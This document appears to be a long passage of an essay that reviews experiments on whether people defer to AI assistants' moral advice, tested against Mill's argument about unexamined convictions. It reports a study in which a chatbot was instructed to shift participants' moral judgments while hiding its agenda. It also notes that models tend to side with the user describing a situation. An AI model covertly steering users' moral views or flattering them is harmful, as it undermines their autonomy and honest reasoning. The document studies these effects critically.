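One experiment points the other way. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's classic conformity studies, in which people gave their answers after hearing a group agree on a wrong one. Researchers at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank gave 165 people 18 trolley-type dilemmas. In 12 of these, the source of influence gave an answer that most people would reject. For one group, the source was six actors on a video call. Two other groups heard a synthetic voice they believed was an autonomous AI system, though a person was playing recordings. In one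 of these groups the voice gave only its answer, and in the other it added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimizing harm.

Venerina and colleagues report that participants conformed more to the voice that gave justifications than to the voice that didn't, and about as much as they did to the six actors. Some participants who heard justifications said in interviews that the AI knew more about ethics than they did. Several who heard only the answers dismissed the AI as badly trained.

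The measure of conformity makes this result hard to rely on. The researchers counted people as more conformist the closer their answers were to a set of "predicted" answers, but they say these came from a control group that had heard no advice. If that is right, the people counted as more conformist had resisted the AI, and the justifications would have backfired. The interviews make it more likely that the description of the predicted answers is wrong than that the conclusion is, but the paper doesn't give enough information to be sure.

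If the conclusion is right, the conflict with the other experiments may arise because the voice recommended things that most participants thought wrong. People may need a reason to accept a surprising moral verdict, while they hardly need one to see the appeal of an extra $100. This is a guess, but it could matter for AI moral defaults, which would usually sound reasonable to the people who ask.

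Venerina and colleagues also compared what participants said aloud with what they wrote on a private form. Among those who heard the six actors, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent for the AI with justifications and 0.8 percent for the AI without them. People went along with other people in public while disagreeing in private, but they had no such reason to go along with an AI. Agreement produced by an AI assistant is therefore likely to be sincere.

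Reasons may also affect whom people want to ask for advice, even if they do little to change people's minds. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to learn what 121 people valued, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user has to choose between attending a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. For someone who put kindness above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because being there shows care. Another recommended it because it would be good for the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

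When choosing whom to ask, participants most often, in 40 percent of cases, picked the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended against the option those values seemed to favor. But when two advisers recommended the same favored option, participants showed no clear preference for the one that shared their reasons. The first result therefore may not mean that people care more about an adviser's reasons than its verdict. They may have liked hearing a different option defended in terms they accepted. Park and colleagues did not measure whether anyone reconsidered a decision.

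### Deferring to a verdict while knowing the reasons

Advice persuades people even when it gives no reasons, and Landes and Krügel both infer from this that people defer to the adviser. The inference is reasonable, because participants who got a bare recommendation learned only which option the adviser favored. If they moved toward that option, the recommendation was probably the cause.

But they may still have had the reasons in mind. A person who reads "sell the laptop for more money" can work out the reason, especially as the rest of the text repeats the two prices, and the trolley dilemma itself states how many lives are at stake. Spelling out reasons that readers already have in mind may add little, whether or not those reasons matter to them. A better test would use a dilemma in which the strongest reason is hard to think of, and see whether people still did as well without being told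 it.

A person can also defer in part. Landes and colleagues treat an adviser's word as evidence that people can weigh alongside other evidence, so someone who was already torn about the laptop might let the assistant's advice decide the matter. That person has deferred but does not hold a dead dogma, because they could still explain the case for selling to the highest bidder, and probably the case for keeping the promise too.

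Conversely, people can respond to reasons and still lack the grounds that Mill wanted them to have. A participant who was convinced by the good reasons for taking the $300 and changed their answer has not deferred. But the advice gave only one side, so they may not know how to answer when the uncle points out that a promise is a promise. By Mill's standard, they are missing most of the case.

Some participants may have moved their answers only to please the experimenters. In the laptop study, they thought they were helping to test a new assistant, and moving a slider a few points had no consequences for them. That cannot explain all of the results, because the people who got absurd reasons moved away from the recommendation. But the case of the uncle was hypothetical, and someone with an actual promise to keep might think harder about the advice, or might be more eager for permission to break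 the promise.

The experiments also tested only advice that takes a side. Krügel and colleagues note that newer versions of ChatGPT recognize the trolley dilemma and no longer recommend either answer. OpenAI's rules call for a survey of views on contested questions, which leaves the reader no verdict to defer to. The evidence for moral deference therefore applies best to questions on which assistants still give a plain answer.

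To learn whether people had adopted a view without its reasons, researchers would have to ask them afterwards to explain it, answer an objection and apply it to a new case. Landes and Krügel instead recorded judgments and ratings of the advice. Their results support the claim that people give weight to an assistant's verdict because it is the assistant's, but do not show how well those people understand the view they end up with.

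### Whether the change lasts

A moral view could not become a received opinion if people dropped it within a week. Landes and Krügel asked people for their judgments right after the advice, so they cannot say how long its effect lasted. Landes and colleagues suspect the effect may be brief, because people who take advice as "good enough" have not thought much about it.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did follow people up in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 participants rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did the job badly. The participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes before rating each act again. For four acts, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, a second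 chatbot talked about harmless subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

The chatbot shifted average ratings in the direction it argued. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and stood at 6.81 two weeks later. It also argued for strictness with 26 participants, whose average ratings of the acts in question rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then stood at 4.67. Average ratings of acts that people had not discussed hardly changed.

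Teng and colleagues write in their abstract that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. They base this on larger effect sizes at the follow-up, but their own tests found no significant difference between the immediate and later ratings. The data are consistent with a shift that lasted at least two weeks, but do not show that it grew.

Even that is less certain than it looks, because the chatbot always argued for a lower rating when someone's first rating was high and for a higher one when it was low. When people rate something again, unusually high ratings tend to fall and unusually low ones tend to rise, even if no one has tried to persuade them. This effect, called regression to the mean, would look the same as successful persuasion.

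Teng and colleagues checked for this by dividing the undiscussed acts into those first rated high and those first rated low. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the session, which is good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect. But by the follow-up, ratings of the undiscussed acts that had started high had also fallen significantly. The researchers emphasize that ratings of the discussed acts held steady over the same two weeks. That is compatible with lasting persuasion, but also with ratings of the undiscussed acts catching up. Comparing the total change from first rating to last for discussed and undiscussed acts would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers do not report this comparison for acts that started high.

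Their overall index of persuasion does not solve the problem. For discussed acts, it counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as a success, so high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise both add to the score. For undiscussed acts, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so they cancel out. Regression to the mean would therefore inflate the score for discussed acts but have little effect on the score for undiscussed ones.

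Unlike the other experiments, this one gave participants no verdict to defer to, which matters for the second premise. Teng and colleagues told the chatbot never to reveal which way it was pushing and never to ask for a new rating. It was to ask questions that raised considerations such as the pressure a wrongdoer was under or the harm someone could have foreseen. Any change in participants' views came through considerations they had spent five minutes discussing, though the chatbot had picked those considerations to lead them one way. An assistant can evidently influence people's moral judgments without their deferring to its conclusions.

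It is unclear whether participants noticed that a chatbot had an agenda. The researchers infer that they did not, because participants rated both chatbots as about equally likable and convincing. But a person can notice a chatbot's agenda and still like it.

Participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer deserved punishment, and these ratings changed little. They did not fall significantly when the chatbot argued for leniency, and when it argued for strictness, they rose significantly only at the follow-up. So a participant could come to think the manager's favoritism less wrong and still want the same penalty for it. Mill would have recognized an opinion that changes only in words, but Teng and colleagues give a plainer explanation. They had instructed the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, and people may judge punishment separately.

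### Views that nobody attacked

The researchers did not challenge the participants' new views during the two weeks, so the experiment measures at most whether those views persist. Premise 4 is about whether the views withstand counterarguments, and testing that requires someone to argue against them.

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, came closer to this. They asked 56 younger and 74 older adults to judge two trolley dilemmas, then showed them counterarguments from ChatGPT. Between 32 and 37 percent reversed their judgment, depending on the dilemma. People who were less confident at the start were more likely to reverse their judgment, but people who trusted AI more in general were not.

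However, the participants had made the challenged judgments themselves, only moments before. To test Mill's prediction, researchers would take a view that people had adopted from an assistant, leave it unchallenged for some weeks, and then present a good argument against it. They would do the same with a second group who had reached that view by arguing it out, and see which group gives it up sooner.

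## What is lost when a moral view is held without its reasons

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), the philosopher Robert Howell imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as reliably as Google Maps gives directions. Someone who wonders whether a steak is worth an animal's suffering types in the question and believes the answer. Howell assumes that moral questions have true answers and that some people know them, but he still sees a problem with relying on the app that doesn't arise with Google Maps. His example suits the argument's third premise, that people who adopt a moral view by deference lack moral understanding of it, because it sets aside any worry that the advice is mistaken.

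Howell defines deference by what sustains a belief rather than what started it. Someone who asks for advice, understands the reason behind it and from then on holds the belief for that reason is not deferring in his sense. The laptop and trolley experiments recorded people's judgments right after the advice, so they captured only how those judgments began. Whether the participants deferred in Howell's sense depends on what would have supported the same judgments a month later.

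Howell also finds some kinds of deference more troubling than others. A person who gives up fish because a scientist says that fish feel pain relies on the scientist only for a fact. Someone who asks a priest whether to lie to their parents about how good they were as parents may already value both honesty and honoring one's parents, and want help only in weighing them. Howell is most troubled by a person who takes the value itself from the adviser. An AI assistant's reply can combine all three. A user who asks whether to pay for a brother's degree might get facts about student loans and help weighing duties they already recognize. If the reply stresses autonomy, as models' replies often do, they might also get a value they had never applied to their family.

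### Understanding as a set of abilities

Many philosophers think that the app's user has knowledge but not understanding. Howell quotes a 2009 list by Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, of what understanding involves. A person who understands why a moral claim is true can follow someone else's explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons when given the conclusion. They can also do both in a similar but not identical case.

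Suppose Mara and Joel have each promised to help a friend move on Saturday and are then offered tickets to a concert that day. Both decide, correctly, that they should keep the promise. Mara asked an AI assistant, which told her to help her friend because it is important to keep one's word, and she thought no further about it. Joel thought about his friend, who had turned down other offers of help because Joel had said he would come.

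A month later, a colleague tells each of them that she is flying home for a long weekend, since they will cover her Monday shift. Neither has agreed, but each nodded when she first talked about it and said nothing when she booked the flight. Joel sees that he is in much the same position as before, because she too has made plans around what he let her believe. Mara remembers that people should keep their promises and that she made none, so the reason the assistant gave her doesn't help her here, even though she can repeat it.

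The problem is less serious if Mara can always ask the assistant again. A reliable assistant would tell her that she owes the colleague something. But she would first have to notice that the shift raises a moral question, and she never took in the reason that would have made her notice. She would also have to describe the situation, and she may leave out the nod and the flight if she doesn't know why promises matter.

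Howell adds that a person who defers may not notice conflicts among their own beliefs. The only good reasons for a new belief may count against something else the person believes, and someone who never learned those reasons cannot see the conflict. They may blame one friend and excuse another in ways that look random to everyone else.

Hills asks for less than Mill did, because none of the abilities on her list requires a person to know the objections to their view. Joel could have all of them and still have no answer to a friend who argues that his offer to carry boxes was only a favor, which Joel can withdraw. He would still meet Hills's standard for understanding why he should keep the promise, but not Mill's, because he knows only his own side of the case.

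Howell doubts that understanding is all that people lack when they defer, and he uses invented characters to show why. Ursula has no philosophical training and can't explain her moral judgments well, but she reliably does the right thing and feels what the situation calls for. Urkel can explain and apply moral theories at length, but he has no moral intuitions and must look up even whether it is bad to cause unnecessary pain. Although Urkel would do well on Hills's list and Ursula badly, Howell finds her admirable and him seriously deficient. He concludes that deferring is a problem because it isolates a belief from the person's character, including the feelings, motives and other convictions that usually accompany it.

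*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects to Hills on different grounds. It equates moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that her account cannot explain why first-personal experience matters so much for achieving it. Mill similarly conceded that people often grasp a proverb only after a misfortune. Someone whose friends broke a promise to help on moving day may understand promises better than someone who can explain them. If so, being unable to state reasons suggests a lack of moral understanding but does not prove it.

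### The case for relying on a better judge

Howell claims only that it would have been better to reach the right moral answer without deferring. He accepts that young children have to defer if they are to become moral agents at all, and that deferring may almost always be right for an adult who could find the answer alone only with substantial effort or sacrifice.

David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* and *A defense of moral deference* (2014) that people sometimes have a duty to defer to someone else's moral judgment. He starts from the premise that people ought to minimize their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. Suppose a person gets hard questions about family duties right seven times in ten, and an adviser gets them right nine times in ten. If the person insists on their own judgment, they are three times as likely to act wrongly. They may understand their decisions better,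 but their relatives suffer from the mistakes.

Paulina Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, thinks that strange examples have made deference look bad. In one, a man sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save the child. Sliwa argues that people are disturbed by his moral ignorance, not by the phone call. In one of her own, more ordinary examples, an engaged couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more toward the wedding. They ask a friend because they stand to gain if the answer is yes and don't trust themselves to judge.

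Sliwa's other reason for deferring is that some people are better at certain moral judgments. She compares recognizing unfairness to reading an X-ray, since both take practice, and suggests that someone with many siblings may have had more practice at recognizing unfairness than an only child. Asking such people can also improve one's own judgment, just as a junior doctor learns from a supervisor's readings.

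These arguments apply only partly to AI assistants. An assistant has no financial stake in the couple's wedding, but Russo and colleagues noted that models tend to side with whoever is describing the situation, so the couple might hear what they hoped to hear. Sliwa's advisers have different strengths because they have lived different lives, and people who took every question to a few similar assistants would lose that variety. Enoch's argument requires some reason to think that the adviser is the better judge, but in the experiment by Landes and colleagues, people followed an assistant about as far after it had given them useless advice as after good advice.

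Landes and colleagues consider deference to a language model particularly inappropriate because the model produces its advice from statistical patterns in language, without any concern for truth. If that makes the advice unreliable, it is a good reason not to defer. But it doesn't support Mill's argument, which starts from the assumption that the advice is true.

Hills has argued that adults have strong reasons to think moral questions through for themselves. According to *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a philosophy blog post, relying on testimony may be less than ideal because understanding is valuable, but it does not follow that people would do better to disregard reliable testimony. If Mara had ignored the assistant, she would not have understood promises any better, and she might have gone to the concert.

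Advice can also lead to understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes mostly deferential testimony from cooperative testimony, and argues that the cooperative kind can be a source of moral understanding. Howell likewise thinks that children begin with weak moral knowledge, which they take on trust from their elders, and that it becomes stronger as they learn the reasons, even if they take some of those on trust too. So the third premise is close to true by definition on the day Mara takes the advice, but whether it stays true depends on whether people who begin with a bare conviction later find reasons for it.

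### Whether people find the reasons later

Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, tested the idea that adults often haven't found reasons for valuing equality or helpfulness, though most have had decades to do so. They proposed that values are cultural truisms, the psychologist William McGuire's term for beliefs so widely shared that their holders have hardly ever heard anyone attack them.

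In the first of three experiments, Maio and Olson asked people to analyze their reasons for particular values, and this changed how the participants rated those values. Maio and Olson argue that this would happen only if people had little support for their values beforehand. Someone who already knew why equality mattered would learn nothing new by listing the reasons. In the second experiment, analyzing reasons changed people's values only when the researchers had not first given them supporting reasons.

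This is indirect evidence, because people may have reasons they can't easily put into words. If they write down whatever comes to mind and then adjust their rating to match, the rating will change even though they had good reasons. Supplying reasons would prevent this too, by giving them something better to write. One result of the third experiment fits this explanation. Among people who tend to adapt their behavior to those around them, ratings made after the analysis predicted related attitudes less well than ratings made before it. The exercise may have made the rating a poorer guide to what these people, at least, valued.

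A later experiment measured this more directly. In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (2009), Maio, Hahn and colleagues gave 90 students at Cardiff University seven minutes to write down reasons. Students asked why equality matters when choosing between a man and a woman for an executive job gave 4.6 reasons on average, while those asked why they liked their favorite coffee-shop drink gave 8.2. The two groups were about equally confident in their reasons.

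Still, the students could give four or five reasons, while Mill's believers had none, and a reason for liking a drink can be as simple as its sweetness. Gregory Maio himself describes the problem as one of depth. In an interview for Opinion Science, *Values with Greg Maio*, he said that people treat values as "backstops for arguments, but rarely could people go further". They will say that discrimination is wrong because equality is important, but have trouble saying why equality is important.

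People may also be unaware that they lack an explanation. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth." People rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, tried to write out how the devices worked, and then lowered their ratings. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that after people tried to explain how a policy would work, they claimed to understand it less and took less extreme positions on it. In a 2021 replication by Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio, people again claimed less understanding but did not moderate their positions.

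These experiments concern how things work, and a person can explain how a carbon tax works without knowing whether it is fair. But if people also overestimate their grasp of moral reasons, Mara will not look for the reasons she lacks, because she will think she has them.

The values in Maio's research came from parents, schools and the surrounding culture, not from AI assistants. The results suggest that people can hold a view for most of their lives without finding much support for it, as the third premise requires, and that this was normal before anyone could consult an AI. To show that assistants make the problem worse, researchers would have to compare people who took a view from an assistant with people who took the same view from a parent or a friend.

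The closest comparison is with research on learning in general. In 2025, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun reported seven experiments in which some people learned about a topic from a language model's summary and others from ordinary web links. Those who read the summary felt they had learned less deeply, and they wrote sparser, less original advice for someone else. This happened even when both groups had access to the same core facts. Melumad and Yun think people learn more when they have to find and combine sources themselves.

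Their topics were practical, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, not moral. Nobody can work out the right time to plant tomatoes just by thinking. Mara already had what she needed to work out why her friend was counting on her, so people may lose less knowledge when an assistant gives them a short answer to a moral question than to a practical one. But they may lose more if the answer comes before they have started to think.

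### Meaning and conduct

Of the losses Mill described, the loss of grounds has the most evidence, though nearly all of it concerns views people learned from other people. A few experiments deal with conduct, and very little evidence deals with the loss of meaning.

In his interview, Maio says that when he and his colleagues asked people in several countries for examples of protecting the environment, Brazilians mentioned saving water but not recycling, while in Britain recycling was the most common example and nobody mentioned saving water. People who all say that the environment is important may therefore mean quite different things. In their 2009 paper, Maio and colleagues point out that some people apply the sanctity of life to abortion but not to capital punishment, while others do the opposite.

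Mill, however, thought that a value nobody disputes becomes a mere phrase, whereas both the Brazilians and the British could give concrete examples of what they valued. Maio thinks the examples differ partly because Britain has plenty of water and because countries promote recycling to different degrees. To test Mill's claim, researchers could check whether people who have argued about a value can say more about what it requires than people who have only heard others praise it.

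Howell notes that a person who is indifferent to opera can learn from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great work and still have no wish to hear it. He thinks someone could likewise learn that it is good to give much of their wealth to the needy without being inclined to give any. Mill made a similar point about Christians who believed that the poor are blessed but did not act on that belief.

*Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (Maio, Olson and colleagues, 2001) tested whether thinking about reasons leads people to act on their values. Some participants listed reasons for valuing equality. Then, in what they thought was a separate study, they divided points between their own team and another, with a strong incentive to favor their own. They divided the points more equally than participants who had only rated how important equality was. In a second experiment, people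 who had thought about reasons for being helpful were more helpful than people who had rated their positive feelings about helpfulness.

These results support Mill's view that people who know the grounds of an opinion are more likely to live by it. But later experiments by Maio and colleagues suggest that the reasons may not explain them. The researchers scored favoritism in the points game from 0, for an equal division, to 72. Students who had given reasons for treating men and women equally averaged 34, while those who had written about drinks averaged 55. Students who had given reasons for treating left-handed and right-handed candidates equally averaged 54, so their reasons made almost no difference, although people in the same student population regard both kinds of discrimination as unacceptable.

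The researchers then left the reasons out. They divided 60 high-school students into three groups. One group spent three minutes reading about job interviews at a café, where cobblestones made it hard for women in heels to walk while giving their presentations. These students averaged 13 in the points game, compared with 30 for those who read a similar story about left-handed candidates and 43 for those who read no story. The familiar example of unfairness made students behave more fairly, even though nobody had asked them why fairness matters.

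The groups in these experiments were small, and participants played the game within minutes of reading or writing. In a bachelor's thesis, *The Motivating Effect of Reasons on Pro-Environmental Behavior*, Hofstra (2024) partly repeated the 2001 research online with 66 people. Those who wrote down reasons for valuing nature offered an average of 33 minutes to a made-up litter-picking event, and those who only rated their feelings about nature offered 41. The difference was not significant, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Hofstra also cites other research in which thinking about reasons made people act more in line with honesty, loyalty and health.

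Mill thought that facing opponents would keep an opinion active in people's lives, and none of these experiments exposed people to opponents. The story about the cobblestones suggests that a good example can have some of the same effect. An AI assistant that gave its users such examples might lead them to treat others more fairly without giving them reasons they could repeat. They would be a little like Ursula, who acts well and can't explain why.

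## Whether unchallenged moral views are easier to overturn

The fourth premise is that moral views people can't explain are easy to overturn when challenged, however long people have held them. For example, someone who treats people fairly without being able to say why may get by until they meet a person who disagrees. Mill thought an unexamined belief might either give way or harden into prejudice, and the premise holds only if it gives way.

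Since about 1960, psychologists have run experiments that attack people's unexamined beliefs. The first experiments dealt with beliefs about health, and only some of the later ones concern morality. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on moral views that people took from an AI assistant.

### Beliefs kept in a germ-free environment

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding counterarguments and seldom by finding supporting reasons. He compared such people to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who has never built up immunity. They are very confident in their beliefs but cannot answer a strong objection when they meet one. McGuire expected cultural truisms to be especially vulnerable because people have been most successful at avoiding objections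 to them.

McGuire's remedy was inoculation. Just as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus, he exposed people to a weakened attack on their belief: he mentioned an objection and then refuted it in detail.

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first test in 1961. They chose health beliefs that American students accepted as truisms, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Students worked through a supportive defence (arguments for the belief) for some truisms and a refutational defence (objections and replies) for others. A few days later, they read a strong attack on each belief and rated how true the belief was from 1 to 15. After the attack, truisms that nobody had defended averaged about 6.6. The average was only slightly higher for those with a supportive defence, at 7.4, but reached 10.3 for those with a refutational defence.

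McGuire's other experiment that year distinguished the effects in more detail. He told 168 students at the University of Illinois that they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking for government jobs. They read messages of about 600 words and underlined the main point of each paragraph. One truism was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. A supportive message explained that check-ups catch illness early. A refutational message answered objections, such as the claim that so many check-ups would overwhelm medical facilities. A later message attacked the truism by developing either the objections the student had already seen refuted or new ones, such as the claim that yearly check-ups turn people into hypochondriacs.

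The table gives students' average belief in four truisms, for those who read the defence before the attack.

| Defence | No attack | Attack with refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | – | 9.9 |
| Supportive | 13.5 | – | 10.5 |
| Refutational | 11.3 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| Both | 12.6 | 11.5 | 11.3 |

Supporting arguments left students more convinced than any other defence did, but did not significantly protect their views against a later attack. An assistant that backs its verdict with good reasons gives users this same kind of defence, so they could become more confident in the view without being much better able to keep it when it is challenged.

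Refutations alone protected a belief almost completely against the objections they dealt with, but not against new ones. Students who had read both refutations and supportive messages held on to their beliefs fairly well against either kind of objection. McGuire thought that hearing an objection makes people realize their belief can be attacked, so they want support for it, which the supportive message provides. Without that message, they have to find support themselves, which takes time. This would explain why refutations alone had protected people against new objections in earlier experiments, where the attack came days later. He suggested that resistance to new objections first grows as people look for reasons, then fades as they lose interest.

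### The replication and the meta-analysis

In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the McGuire and Papageorgis experiment online with 679 students from three Dutch universities. They used one of the original truisms, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind, and a new one, that it is very important to invest in education. Students read essays supporting both truisms, essays refuting objections to both, or nothing. Two to seven days later, they all read attacks on the truisms.

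Belief fell by 1.4 points among students who had read refutations, 2.2 points among those who had read nothing, and 2.4 points among those who had read supporting arguments. As in the 1960s, supporting arguments gave no protection.

The benefit of refutation was smaller than these figures suggest, because reading about objections had already left the inoculated students slightly less convinced before the attack. After the attack they averaged 11.5, compared with about 11 in the other two groups. On the education truism, inoculated students did better than those who had read nothing, but on the antibiotics truism the difference was not significant. Fransen and colleagues point out that the antibiotics essays were over 60 years old and may no longer have been credible.

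John Banas and Stephen Rains combined the results of several dozen inoculation experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis. On average, inoculated people resisted an attack by about 0.4 standard deviations more than people with no defence, and by about 0.2 more than people who had received supporting arguments. Only about half of the studies made the second comparison. The meta-analysis excludes McGuire's own experiments because he reported too few statistics to calculate their effect sizes.

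Banas and Rains also tested McGuire's prediction that resistance would rise and then fall over time, and did not find that pattern. Resistance seemed to hold up for about two weeks and then weaken, but the differences between shorter and longer delays were not statistically significant. If the protection does wear off in weeks, a person who thought a question through once, years ago, may now be nearly as vulnerable to counterarguments as someone who never did. That would fit Mill's view that opponents should keep contesting an opinion.

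### Weakened or overturned

These experiments support the fourth premise up to a point. Belief in a truism that almost everyone accepts can fall a lot after a single essay, and it falls less in people who have met some objections. But Mill predicted that such beliefs would give way to a slight argument, and most of these did not. On the scale that Fransen and colleagues used, 13 to 15 meant definitely true and 10 to 12 meant probably true. Students with no defence went from 13.1 to 10.9, so a typical student stopped being certain but still thought the truism was probably right. Undefended beliefs fell below the middle of the scale only in the 1961 experiment with Papageorgis.

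The attacks were several hundred words long, sounded authoritative, and presented invented evidence as the findings of modern research. It was reasonable for students to become less certain about penicillin after reading such an essay, and even a student who knew a lot about penicillin might have done so. Attacks on moral views rely less on supposed discoveries. An attack on the duty to keep promises, for example, is unlikely to claim that scientists have found promises to be less binding than people thought.

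The experiments also had no group of people who had grown up arguing about the beliefs being tested, which is the comparison Mill would have wanted most, because all the beliefs were truisms, such as the value of toothbrushing. The inoculated students come closest, but they had read the objections only days before, in an essay by the experimenters that also refuted them, rather than hearing them from someone who believed them.

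McGuire warned against applying his results to controversial beliefs. People who know that others disagree with them have a motive to remember supporting arguments, so he expected those arguments to protect a controversial belief better than they protected a truism. Many of the questions people ask AI assistants are controversial. Someone who asks about euthanasia already knows that people disagree about it, and may read the assistant's reasons more carefully than the students read an essay on the benefits of check-ups.

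A belief can also stop being a truism. When Fransen and colleagues tested possible topics on 56 students, none of the truisms from the original experiment scored high enough to count as one. The researchers suggest that people today are more critical and come across more conflicting opinions. Medical advice has changed too. Another of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year, which few doctors would now recommend.

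### An attack on equality

Health truisms are a poor guide to morality if people hold moral values more deeply. Maio and Olson had proposed that values are truisms, so they had reason to expect values to be vulnerable in the same way. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) tested this in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, using a message that attacked the value of equality.

In the first experiment, some participants came up with reasons for equality before receiving a message against it, and others refuted arguments against equality. Both groups were less persuaded by the message than people who had done neither. In the second experiment, participants refuted objections themselves, read material about reasons for and against equality, or did both. Each exercise helped them resist the message, and those who did both resisted it best. People who had prepared also argued more against the message,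 which seemed to explain why they kept rating equality as important.

The first experiment counts against Mill's emphasis on opponents. Some participants thought only about why equality matters, with no opponent and no need to imagine one. They also became harder to persuade, though in Mill's view they had learned the smaller part of the case.

The result also conflicts with McGuire's finding that supporting arguments gave no real protection. McGuire's remark about controversial beliefs may explain more of this conflict than differences in method do. People know that others disagree about how much equality a society should have, so they may have seen some point in collecting reasons for it. Another possible reason is that Bernard and colleagues had people produce the arguments, while McGuire's Illinois students only read them. But in the experiment with Papageorgis, some students wrote their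 defences and others read them, and Fransen and colleagues say the results were the same.

Reading can also make views harder to overturn if people connect it to something they care about. According to *Opening the mind before it closes*, people who consider a persuasive message in light of their important values think about it more thoroughly and form attitudes that are more resistant to later attack. An assistant that relates its advice to the user's values might therefore produce views that last better under criticism, even if it never mentions an objection.

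### Defending the opposite answer

People can also abandon a moral position without hearing any argument against it. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people walking through a park in Sweden and gave them a survey on a clipboard. Half rated moral principles, such as whether protecting citizens' integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated issues in the news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

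When participants turned the first page over the back of the clipboard, a strip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the clipboard and came off the page. This exposed a second set of statements underneath, two of which meant the opposite of the originals. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should not monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should. The researchers asked participants to read out these answers and explain them.

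Participants failed to correct more than half of the reversed answers, and 69 percent of participants accepted at least one. Many gave clear and coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. The reversals they missed had typically moved an answer by 4.4 points on a nine-point scale, so their original answers had not been close to neutral. Even when answers were at the ends of the scale, participants missed about a third of the reversals.

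This effect, known as choice blindness, suggests that some people can defend a moral position without having any grounds for it. If a person argues just as well for monitoring e-mail as against it, the original opinion probably did not depend on those arguments. Asking someone to give reasons for a view may therefore be a poor test for dead dogma, because the answer could reflect how good they are at inventing reasons.

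Participants in the park trusted a form that seemed to be in their own handwriting and accepted an answer for a minute or two, which is still some way from losing a conviction. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in such experiments can come to prefer the option they had rejected, but describe this as happening within seconds. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported that a similar trick shifted political attitudes and that some of the shift remained a week later.

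People who held stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice the reversal, but people who described their moral opinions in general as strong were not. Among participants who called themselves politically active, those surveyed on current issues noticed more often than those surveyed on principles. This suggests that involvement in a particular dispute protects people better than a general sense of being principled, roughly as Mill would have predicted.

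### Judgments that outlast their reasons

Other moral judgments are extremely hard to change. In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, described an experiment in which students read about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students thought this was wrong. An interviewer then played devil's advocate and challenged each reason they gave. If a student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer pointed out that the siblings had used contraception.

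Students often gave up their reasons but kept their judgment. Some said they couldn't explain why, but just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and took it as evidence that people make moral judgments by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

On this account, the belief that incest is wrong is a nearly perfect example of what Mill had in mind. Almost everyone shares it, hardly anyone hears it challenged, and some people cannot defend it. Yet when a devil's advocate of the kind Mill recommended argues against the belief and wins, the students do not change their minds.

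Edward Royzman and two colleagues disputed this in 2015. They argued that many people in these experiments do have reasons, which the interviewer refuses to accept. A student may not believe the story's claim that Julie and Mark will come to no harm, because in life people can't know that in advance. Or the student may think that breaking such a basic rule is wrong in itself. When Royzman and his colleagues set aside everyone with a reason of this kind, hardly anyone still counted as dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied with experiments in which people agreed with such reasons when shown them, but had often failed to mention them or did not apply them consistently to other cases.

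If Royzman is right, the students had grounds for their judgment, so their firmness is little evidence about beliefs held without any. But the fourth premise's main difficulty largely remains, because the students kept their judgment even when they could not defend it to a determined critic's satisfaction and so, by Mill's standard, did not know their case.

The American psychologist Linda Skitka has studied a more general source of resistance, moral conviction, which she measures by asking people how closely their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs. Someone can score very high without being able to argue for the position. In a 2012 experiment on the torture of suspected terrorists, Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Skitka led opponents of torture to believe that most of the others in their group supported it. Those with stronger moral convictions moved less toward the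 majority, even after the researchers allowed for other signs of a strong opinion.

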